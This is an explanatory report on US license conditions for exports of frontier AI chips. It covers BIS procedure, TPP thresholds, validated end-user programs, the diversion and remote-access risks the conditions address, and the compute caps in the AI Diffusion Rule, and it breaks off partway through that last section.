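# Security conditions attached to licensed exports of frontier AI chips

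## Export licenses for AI chips and the risks their conditions address

The United States requires exporters to get a license before shipping the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to many parts of the world. Companies use these chips in large data centers to train AI models and run them for customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants the licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose current legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS released its first controls aimed at AI chips on October 7, 2022 (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023), and has rewritten them repeatedly since.

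A license can set conditions on who owns the data center that receives the chips, who works there, which customers may rent computing time, and what the operator has to report. These conditions matter because the chips keep working for years after delivery, in buildings that US officials rarely visit.

### Chips and destinations that need a license

BIS sorts controlled products by classification number. AI chips fall mainly under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090; "advanced chips" here means both. BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 covers those of missile technology concern, including several Gulf states, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

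BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a license for advanced chips going to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer US partners. The rule now in force, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

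Supplying chips to a company also requires a license if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where its data center is. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by building in Europe. BIS restated this in guidance dated May 31, 2026, according to an explainer from Timewell.

### From application to license

In a license application, the exporter describes the items, their intended use and every party to the deal. For AI chips, the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026 also required the exporter to state the combined computing power of all the chips in the shipment.

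BIS then has nine days to request missing documents, approve the application, give notice that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to other departments. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the EAR that sets out this procedure, gives the Departments of Defense, Energy and State the right to review any application. The statute behind the EAR, the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, also lists the Director of National Intelligence among the officials the President is to rely on.

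Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, and BIS treats silence as consent. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects to the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. If the department still objects, it has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which also votes within 11 days, and then five more to appeal to the President. The application must be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days.

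Cases can take much longer than the deadline suggests, because it is paused while US officials check the recipient's identity and reliability, while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the recipient will use the goods, and while BIS and the applicant discuss conditions. A large data center project could plausibly involve all three. Applications can also stall despite the deadline. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) described a hold on applications that February and said BIS hoped to return to normal as political appointees took up their posts.

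Reviewers follow a stated policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as an automatic "no", which is close to the practical effect, though the law allows exceptions. Under *case-by-case review*, the departments start with no presumption and weigh the particular chips, recipient and safeguards. The policy affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year.

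Case-by-case review also makes conditions important, because safeguards can decide whether a license is granted. A department may make its approval depend on them. If BIS intends to refuse, it must state in its letter any changes or restrictions that would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. As a result, applicants and the government negotiate much of what a license contains.

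### How a condition binds the exporter and the recipient

A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value, and generally lasts four years. If a company named on it changes owners, the license holder should apply again. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice.

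The exporter holds the license and is responsible for all its terms except those directed at another party. It must send each condition in writing to the party that has to follow it and, where the license requires it, collect a written acknowledgment. The recipient's own duty comes from General Prohibition Nine in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which forbids violating the terms or conditions of a license. A US court may have little power over a data center company in another country, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue an order that denies named persons access to items under the EAR. This threat is stronger for a company that needs more American chips next year than for one that already has what it wants.

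Data centers complicate this arrangement because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may handle physical security or control logins. BIS acknowledged this in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of answers about the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. Under the draft procedure, the owner of the chips would have applied, and BIS could have asked the other companies for written assurances.

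License conditions can also lapse if BIS drops the license requirement for a chip or makes the chip eligible for a license exception (a standing permission that needs no application). The conditions then no longer bind the exporter or the recipient, though earlier violations can still be penalized. Because chips age quickly and BIS has changed its thresholds before, a condition meant to last for the life of a data center may end sooner.

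### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A chip can go from Taiwan to a server assembler and on to a data center without entering the United States. US export rules still apply to it under a foreign direct product rule.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The foreign-made item must be an advanced chip, a server containing one, or a closely related product. It must also be the direct product of specified technology or software under US jurisdiction, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology or software. Taiwan's chip plants depend on American manufacturing tools, so their advanced chips qualify. The rule applies to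 any destination. BIS kept that scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, applies its license requirements to a foreign-made chip that falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as it would to an American one. A shipment doesn't need a license just because the chip falls under the EAR, but where BIS's rules require one, General Prohibition Three forbids shipping the chip from abroad without a license or a license exception.

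BIS has used this technique more over time. A December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended it to more chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the rule also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The following month, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies that export an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is a controlled data center chip, unless they can overcome the presumption by one of the routes in the rules.

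A chip remains under US jurisdiction after delivery. Sending it from one foreign country to another, such as from a licensed data center in Malaysia to Shenzhen, is a *reexport*. Changing its user or use within one country, such as by selling it to another firm in Malaysia, is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require a new license. Renting out chips doesn't fit these definitions well, because the customer logs in over a network and the chips stay where they are. BIS wrote the November 2026 remote access rule to cover that case.

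### Measuring computing power

The EAR expresses the power of a chip as *total processing performance* (TPP). The technical notes in the October 2023 rule give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of this arithmetic. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the speeds more comparable. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one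 is used.

Analysts use Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as a common yardstick. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the SXM version, the more powerful of two. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but BIS counts only the speed without it. That speed is half as high, or 1,979 trillion, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. Multiplying it by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The PCIe version has a TPP of 12,104.

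A data center chip falls under the strictest classification, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under it if its *performance density*, roughly TPP per square millimeter of silicon, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get around the TPP limit by using a larger number of small, dense chips.

Because the TPP of individual chips can be added together, rules can also apply it to whole data centers. The 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 remote access rule equals the combined TPP of about 758 H100s. However, TPP measures arithmetic performance but not memory, which often limits how fast a model can run. The H200 rule therefore limits memory bandwidth as well as setting a ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

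### The risks behind the conditions

The most familiar worry is diversion, in which chips leave the United States or Taiwan lawfully and then move to a person or place that the license does not allow. BIS cited it as the reason for adding the five countries in November 2026. Harithas attributes part of the problem to data center companies building where power is cheap and incentives are generous, because each new site gives smugglers another opening. Bans on onward transfer, security in transit, inventory reports and inspections all address diversion, as do limits on quantity, which leave fewer surplus chips to smuggle.

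A company barred from obtaining frontier AI chips may still be able to use them remotely by renting access. To address this risk, the operator screens its customers by identifying who they are and where their ultimate parents are headquartered, then refuses, limits or reports some of them. Counting chips does not detect this kind of use, because all the chips can be in place even when a barred company is using them.

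Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere without paying to train it. Conditions on computer security and staff vetting address this risk. The drafted AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how fast data could leave a system and confined users to narrow software interfaces. It would also have required FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

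Authorized users may themselves misuse the chips. The November 2026 rule lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses that concern BIS. KPMG's summary of the October 2022 rule includes surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* also describes efforts to keep US technology from being used for surveillance and repression. To address these risks, license conditions limit how the chips may be used and require checks on users, including checks against the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that face extra license requirements. The limits on use are hard to verify because a chip that runs a chatbot can also simulate a weapon.

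Last, a host government could seize a data center, or an invading army could capture it, with the chips intact. Revoking the license would not disable them. Conditions can reduce the loss by limiting how much computing power is in any one country. Harithas writes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have barred US companies with a worldwide approval from placing more than 7 percent of their computing power in any single country outside the group of close allies. Conditions can also favor American operators, or keep a site dependent on American spare parts, repairs and software updates. A written promise from the recipient protects least against this risk, because the party that made it may no longer be in charge.

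### Legal steps from October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS releases its first controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS releases new chip thresholds based on TPP and extends the license requirement to more countries. |
| April 4, 2024 | A follow-up rule corrects and clarifies the October 2023 controls. |
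| October 2, 2024 | BIS opens its validated end-user program, a form of advance approval, to data centers. |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and two new foreign direct product rules take effect. |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and a control on model weights. |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes due diligence duties for chip foundries and packaging companies. |
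| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| September 30, 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties; it later stays this until November 9, 2026. |
| January 15, 2026 | The H200 rule allows case-by-case review of some chip exports to China and Macau. |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS issues guidance on companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. |
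| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect, adds five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

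## Approving a data center in advance

A license covers one exporter's sales to particular recipients. A data center operator that buys chips from one company and servers from another may therefore depend on several licenses, each with its own quantity limit and expiry date. Under a validated end user (VEU) authorization, BIS instead examines the recipient once, and any exporter may then ship the approved items to it without applying for a license.

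BIS created the VEU program in June 2007 and for 17 years used it for industrial sites in China and India, including chip factories. On October 2, 2024, it opened the program to data centers through a rule in the Federal Register (2024), *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. BIS renamed the older approvals General VEU authorizations and called the new type Data Center VEU. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the data center program less than 15 weeks later, in January 2025.

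### Which sites and items qualified

Either the data center's operator or an exporter that wanted to supply it could apply. The site had to be in a country where advanced chips needed a license, but not in D:5. In October 2024 that meant mainly the D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS did not separately restrict where the applicant could be headquartered. In principle, a company with a Chinese parent could have applied for a site in the Gulf, but it would have had to disclose its ownership, and approval seems very unlikely.

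An approval could cover any item the data center needed that was on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled products, and required a license for that country. A single approval could cover chips, servers and network equipment. BIS excluded items it controls for missile technology or crime control reasons, and the "600 series", its label for military items.

The approval also required the operator to use the items only at its own facility. It could move them within the country only to another of its approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them to another country. BIS also let General VEU holders use facilities under their "effective control", but it left those words out for data centers. An operator renting space in another company's building would probably have had to ask BIS whether the site counted as its own.

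### What applicants disclosed

The request took the form of a letter asking for an advisory opinion, the procedure companies use to ask BIS how the rules apply to them. Under Supplement No. 8 to Part 748 of the EAR, every VEU applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and its ties to governments and military organizations. For each item it wanted, it had to give the classification, technical specifications, intended use and the address where it would use the item. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the limits on use and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

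BIS asked data centers for considerably more:

- the reasons why the site needed the controlled items
- any dealings with organizations on the Entity List or on BIS's separate list of military end users
- current and potential customers
- physical security and login controls at each location, and the policies on which employees get access
- an information security plan, with sections on cybersecurity, logging, staff vetting and the handling of incidents
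- for cloud providers, the standard configuration of the service and the method of managing customers' identities and access
- a technology control plan stating how much computing power each intended use requires
- the network's architecture and service providers
- a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain
- the company's export control training and compliance procedures

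The technology control plan let the reviewers check whether an operator's order matched its stated uses. If those uses needed 5,000 chips and the operator asked for 20,000, the reviewers could ask about the other 15,000, which might end up with a smuggler or an undisclosed customer.

The customer list was probably the hardest item to supply. An operator seeking approval for a site it has not yet built may have signed few customers, and those it has may not want a foreign government to know about them. BIS let applicants leave customers out only if a law forbade disclosure or in similarly exceptional circumstances, so an ordinary confidentiality clause might not have qualified.

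BIS treated everything in a request as a continuing statement of fact, so applicants had to report any material change promptly, both during review and after approval. A new shareholder or a different security contractor could plausibly count as material.

### The committee and the host government

The End-User Review Committee decides VEU requests. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies joining as appropriate. The same four departments review license applications, but for VEU requests they judge a company and its site instead of a transaction.

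The committee considered the applicant's history of legitimate use, its compliance with US export controls, and its ability to prevent diversion and misuse of computing power. It also considered the applicant's relationships with American and foreign firms and its plans for future technology, and could require officials to visit the site before approval. None of these factors had a fixed weight or a passing score, so an applicant could satisfy every item in Supplement No. 8 and still not know how the committee would decide.

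Approval also depended on the applicant's national government, which BIS wrote would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. Export Compliance Daily (2024) also reported that the host country would have to do this. The assurances could cover the country's own export controls and its adherence to multilateral control regimes, which are agreements among supplier countries to coordinate their restrictions.

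However, BIS stated this expectation only in its explanation of the rule. The text it added to the EAR required the committee to consider the host country's export controls but did not mention a formal assurance. The committee might therefore have had some room to approve a strong applicant whose government was slow to act. An operator would still have been unwise to apply without its government's support, because the departments that wanted the assurances also decided the applications.

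### What the approval letter contained

If the committee approved a request, BIS sent a letter granting VEU status. It stated which items exporters could ship to the data center and which conditions the operator had to meet. BIS wrote the conditions for each case according to the risks, and its rule gave five examples:

- physical security and login controls
- no access for people working for entities or countries of concern
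- no access for anyone working for a party on the Entity List
- inspections by US officials as necessary
- no computing power above set thresholds for entities or countries of concern

The last example dealt with rented computing power two years before BIS wrote a general rule on remote access. A condition in a VEU letter could cover rentals because the operator had accepted it in exchange for approval, so BIS did not have to argue that renting out a chip was an export.

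After the letter, BIS adds approved recipients to Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, a public table of companies, eligible items and addresses. Before the first shipment, each exporter had to collect a certification from the operator about the intended use and the operator's compliance with the program. The exporter then had to tell the operator in writing which items it was shipping under the authorization. The operator reported to BIS twice a year on its inventory, its customers and their use of the computing power.

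### Work and certainty compared with separate licenses

BIS's older page *Validated End-User Program* lists two advantages over individual licenses: an exporter can ship as soon as it receives an order, and the recipient does not have to wonder whether BIS will approve the next order. The October 2024 rule also set no expiry date or fixed quantity limit, whereas a license normally has both. BIS could still have written such limits into a letter as conditions.

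Advance approval can save suppliers many license applications. When BIS withdrew VEU status from three chip plants in China in 2025, it estimated that their suppliers would have to submit 1,000 more applications a year, or more than 300 per plant. Approving a data center would save fewer, because chip plants need a steady flow of tools, parts and materials from many suppliers, while a data center receives most of its controlled equipment in a few large deliveries. An ordinary license may well have been less trouble for an operator planning one delivery from one supplier.

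Applicants also had to do a great deal of work before they saw any saving. BIS expected the October 2024 rule to produce only about ten applications. Its paperwork estimate allowed 29.4 minutes for each, the standard figure for its electronic application system, or about five hours in total. Even one of the required security plans would take longer than that to write, so the estimate is a poor guide to the work involved.

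The two procedures also divide responsibility differently. Under a license, the exporter is responsible for most of the terms, even those that concern a data center it does not run. Under the VEU program, the operator made the promises, reported directly to BIS and could lose its VEU status. The VEU approach suits conditions on the operator's staff and customers, which a chip seller can hardly supervise.

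A refusal created no new license requirement and did not bar the applicant from receiving goods under ordinary licenses. But the applicant would have given four US departments a detailed account of its customers and network, and those departments would also review any later license application.

### One approval for many countries, or one for each

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the program in two. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies were to comply from May 15, according to a US Government Accountability Office decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, but *Part 748* of its regulations still contained the text in May 2026.

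A Universal validated end user (UVEU), or its ultimate parent, would have had to be headquartered in the United States or one of a short list of close partners. It could have built data centers anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau with one approval, subject to limits on how it spread its computing power. BIS was to decide complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". The company would have had to notify BIS of each new location 180 days before the first shipment, but would not have had to apply again. BIS also committed not to add requirements beyond Supplement No. 10 when it granted the original application. A large American cloud company could therefore have known nearly all the terms before it applied.

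A National validated end user (NVEU) could have come from a much wider range of countries, again excluding D:5 and Macau. It would have needed a separate approval for each country where it built, so a Gulf company building at home and in two other countries would have applied three times. Each approval would have capped the company's total computing power in that country. BIS could also have added requirements to those in Supplement No. 10, based on the location and its risks. Companies from close partner countries could also have applied for NVEU status, which might have suited a firm with only one foreign site.

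In both cases the owner of the chips would have had to apply. If another company operated them, that company would have needed its own UVEU or NVEU status. Requiring both to qualify would have prevented an approved owner from handing the chips to an operator that BIS had never examined, but it would also have made it harder for a financing company to own chips that a specialist ran.

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | UVEU, as drafted | NVEU, as drafted |
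|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | No separate test | United States or a close partner | Most countries outside D:5 and Macau |
| Possible sites | Countries where advanced chips needed a license, except D:5 | Anywhere except D:5 and Macau | Anywhere except D:5 and Macau |
| Approvals | One for each country | One for all countries | One for each country |
| Host government assurances | BIS expected them | No provision for them | BIS could seek them |
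| Conditions | Written for each case | Supplement No. 10 | Supplement No. 10, plus others where BIS saw a need |
| Customers in regular reports | Names and a description of their use | Not required | Names |

The provision on host governments was weaker than in October 2024. Under the drafted text, the United States and the host government "may" have exchanged assurances before BIS approved an NVEU. BIS could have insisted on an agreement, but the text did not require one. UVEU approval relied on the company and its home country, and the host government had no formal role.

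The two categories depend mainly on where a company is headquartered, which is a debatable choice. A headquarters in a friendly country gives US officials a company they can more easily question and penalize, wherever its buildings are, but it does not address risks from the local police, power company or army. A headquarters test can also treat two similar data centers in the same city very differently because of who owns them. The October 2024 program avoided this by examining each site and asking something of each host government, but this made decisions slower and less predictable.

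Supplement No. 10 contained the 19 common conditions. The first, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, required a credible plan for, or a record of, meeting security standards, obeying US export controls and respecting human rights. The sixth dealt with the geographic spread of computing power, and others covered matters such as Chinese equipment, model weights and inspections. Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 set baseline security obligations, which companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet, according to a Hogan Lovells summary on JD Supra.

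### Whether any data center was approved

The public record does not show whether BIS ever approved a data center under any of these arrangements. When the program opened in October 2024, Supplement No. 7 listed eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all with General authorizations. In May 2026, it still listed AMD, Applied Materials, a Boeing composites plant and Lam Research with General authorizations.

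That is weak evidence that no company applied or was approved. The drafted rules let an approved company use its BIS letter as proof of status before its address appeared on the list, so an approval could go unlisted for some time. BIS also keeps information about license applications confidential unless senior Commerce officials agree to release it, and requests that it refused or never decided may have left no public record.

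The timing makes an early approval unlikely. An applicant under the October 2024 rule would have had less than 15 weeks to write its plans, obtain its government's assurances and get through the committee before the AI Diffusion Rule changed the requirements. A Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, announced codes for reporting shipments to the new rule's UVEUs and NVEUs in the federal filing system, but BIS abandoned the rule four months after publishing it.

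From then until November 2026, the regulations still set out how to apply for UVEU or NVEU status, but BIS had said that it would not enforce the rule behind them. That promise was clear enough for the rule's prohibitions, but it left unclear whether BIS would process a company's application for the status. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid, though its remark concerns provisions that had codified earlier BIS guidance.

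### What remained after November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 remote access rule ended part of this confusion. It rescinded the worldwide license requirement and other changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, and amended Part 748, which contains the VEU program. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes this as formalizing the May 2025 decision. UVEU status, NVEU status and Supplement No. 10 all came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so the new rule almost certainly removed them too.

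The status of the October 2024 program is less clear. BIS created it in a separate, earlier rule, so undoing only the AI Diffusion Rule's changes would restore the original Data Center VEU, with its individually written conditions and host government assurances. But BIS could also have removed data centers from the program when it amended Part 748, and its summary of the November rule does not mention the VEU program.

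Morrison Foerster's overview identifies only two surviving provisions, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception for chip manufacturing. Neither concerns advance approval of data centers. It therefore remains unclear whether BIS abolished the Data Center VEU program and whether operators can now apply for that status.

If the October 2024 wording is back, it covers more countries than it did before. It applied to any country outside D:5 where advanced chips needed a license, and since November 2026 those countries have included the five that BIS added that month. Local operators there would have the most to gain, because US-headquartered companies are already exempt, subject to reporting.

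### How Samsung and SK hynix lost their approvals

General VEU status shows how long an advance approval can last and how quickly it can end. Two South Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix, had held it since at least 2013 for their plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, China. After BIS amended the approvals in October 2023, they covered every item subject to the EAR that the plants needed to make their memory chips, except extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

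Less than two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew them. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on September 2, removed Samsung, SK hynix and Intel's former site in Dalian from the list, effective December 31, 2025. The End-User Review Committee had decided on the removal, according to the notice, but BIS gave no reason and did not accuse the companies of breaking any condition. BIS did not have to invite public comment first, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

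Annual licenses later replaced the approvals for Samsung and SK hynix. The plants could still receive American equipment, but the new permission expires every year, whereas VEU status lasted until BIS acted to end it. A delay in renewing a license can therefore interrupt the companies' supplies, which disputes and delays in Washington did not do under VEU status.

Friedman and O'Casey of the law firm Holland & Knight note in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) that BIS had removed three other companies from the program in December 2024. Six of the eleven companies on the list in October 2024 had therefore lost their status by the end of 2025.

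The comparison with data centers is limited because all six companies had their approved sites in China, which the data center program excluded from the start. US policy toward China was tightening throughout the period, so an operator in a friendly Gulf state might reasonably expect steadier treatment. But BIS could still have revised, suspended or revoked that operator's VEU status, in whole or in part, under the same provision.

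The three companies that BIS removed in 2025 had about 120 days before their status ended. The drafted UVEU procedure required 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data center, so on the same timetable a company could have given notice of a site and lost its approval before any chips arrived.

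## Limits on how much computing power may go abroad

Under ordinary licensing, BIS decides with each application how many chips an approved buyer may receive. In the AI Diffusion Rule, it instead set maximum totals in advance for individual buyers, whole countries and companies with VEU status. BIS never enforced these totals, but they remain the most detailed limits it has written on how much computing power may leave the United States.

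The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains the change. Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from military and intelligence services in a few countries. The new limits applied to large clusters in countries that BIS otherwise considered acceptable, because training the most advanced models requires very many chips.

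### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, which analysts call tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries except Iceland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies headquartered in these countries could have received any number of chips within the group without a license. They would first have had to certify that, without BIS's permission, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

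BIS kept its existing restrictions on D:5 countries and Macau. All the remaining countries, well over a hundred, formed the middle group, which included Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Most of the limits described here applied to this group.

The middle group also included 19 NATO members, among them Poland and Czechia. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly the whole US chip industry, complained to BIS about this, though it incorrectly put the number at more than twenty. The association wanted BIS to use its existing groups of low-risk countries, A:5 and A:6, instead of drawing up a new list. Harithas suspects that BIS left out some dependable allies because it doubted they could enforce export controls as strictly as the United States does.

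### How BIS would have counted a shipment

Small orders from the middle group needed no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exporters to send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, and these orders did not count against any national total.

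For the exemption, BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not have multiplied its limit by ordering through subsidiaries. The Census Bureau notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* adds that the exemption did not cover sales through distributors and that recipients had to tell BIS when they reached the annual limit.

Larger orders needed a license, unless the buyer had VEU status, and counted against the destination country's allocation. Exporters had to apply separately for each country, according to CustomsMobile. Each country in the middle group had 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 through 2027, so a country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Once a country reached its total, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a presumption of denial. A government could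 have doubled its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Companies with National Validated End User (NVEU) status had their own allocation in each country where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved them. This allocation rose each year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 320,000 at the end of 2027. In its public answers, BIS gave the example of a company that bought chips under licenses before becoming an NVEU. Those purchases counted against the host country's allocation, while later ones would have counted only against the company's own. Shipments to Universal Validated End Users (UVEUs) did not count against the country's allocation either.

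| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100 equivalents | Counted against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient and year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | No |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 | Yes |
| Country allocation with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | Yes |
| NVEU in one country, end of 2025 | about 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | No |
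| NVEU in one country, end of 2026 | about 4.27 billion | about 270,000 | No |
| NVEU in one country, end of 2027 | about 5.06 billion | about 320,000 | No |
| UVEU | a share of the company's own fleet | a share of the company's own fleet | No |

A country could therefore have received far more chips than its allocation. Thirty universities that each bought 1,700 H100s under the exemption would have received a total of 51,000 in a single year, slightly more than the three-year allocation. Two local companies with NVEU status could have added 640,000 by the end of 2027, and American cloud companies could have brought in more. News reports of a "50,000-chip cap" on a country would be accurate only for licensed sales to buyers without VEU status.

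### What the allocations could have trained

BIS wrote that the country allocation would let buyers develop any models "short of the frontier". According to Harithas, the rule put the frontier at 10^26 training operations. The allocation of 790 million TPP would reach that total in about two months if the chips ran at 40 percent of their full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives speed in trillions of operations per second, so the full speed at 16 bits is about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second.

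A single cluster containing the whole allocation could therefore have trained a frontier model, as BIS defined it. BIS may have expected many buyers to share the allocation and the leading developers to move well past 10^26 by 2027. The exemption for small orders fits its stated purpose better, because 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to complete the same training run.

A National Validated End User with 320,000 H100 equivalents would have needed about nine days to train a frontier model. At that scale, a quantity limit could not prevent frontier training, so the Bureau of Industry and Security banned it directly. Under Supplement No. 10, validated end users could not train such a model outside the allied group without permission.

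The caps limit total computing power, so they allow fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. Harithas calculates that the country allocation of about 50,000 H100s equals 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s, and that the exemption's 1,700 H100s equal fewer than 500 GB300s. One estimate he cites has the performance of AI hardware doubling every 1.9 years, and some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported a nearly fourfold rise in the TPP of their products over two years. Harithas describes the cap as tightening over time. The total computing power allowed to a country stays the same, but its share of the world's computing power shrinks because buyers in the United States and allied countries can keep adding chips.

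### Limits on a UVEU's own fleet

For UVEUs, BIS set percentages instead of fixed amounts. It added up the TPP of all the chips classified under 3A090.a that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere in the world. Three limits applied to this total:

- at most 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allied countries
- at most 7 percent in any single country outside that group
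- for companies headquartered in the United States, at most 50 percent outside the United States

A US company with one million H100 equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, could have placed at most 500,000 abroad. Of those, at most 250,000 could have been outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country there. Placing the full 250,000 in the middle group would have required at least four countries and left room for only 250,000 more in places such as Japan and Germany. A Japanese company of the same size would have faced the 25 and 7 percent limits but could have kept the other 750,000 anywhere in the allied group.

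The White House expected the 7 percent limit to allow "hundreds of thousands of chips" in countries around the world. A company would have needed a fleet of about 2.9 million H100 equivalents to place even 200,000 in one country, and almost 4.6 million to match the 320,000 that a local NVEU could have had by the end of 2027.

Percentage limits restrict small companies much more than large ones. A US cloud provider with 20,000 H100 equivalents could have placed only 1,400 in Malaysia as a UVEU, fewer than a Malaysian university could have bought in a year without a license. A company must own about 24,000 H100 equivalents before UVEU status allows it more than one year of the license exemption would.

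### When the fleet grows or old chips retire

A company at its limits could expand abroad only by expanding at home too. If the US company with one million H100 equivalents added 500,000 in the United States, its limits would rise to 750,000 abroad, 375,000 outside the allied group and 105,000 in any one country there. Each additional H100 abroad therefore required another in the United States, and each one outside the allied group required three inside it. Each one in a country already at 7 percent required about 13.3 elsewhere (93 divided by 7).

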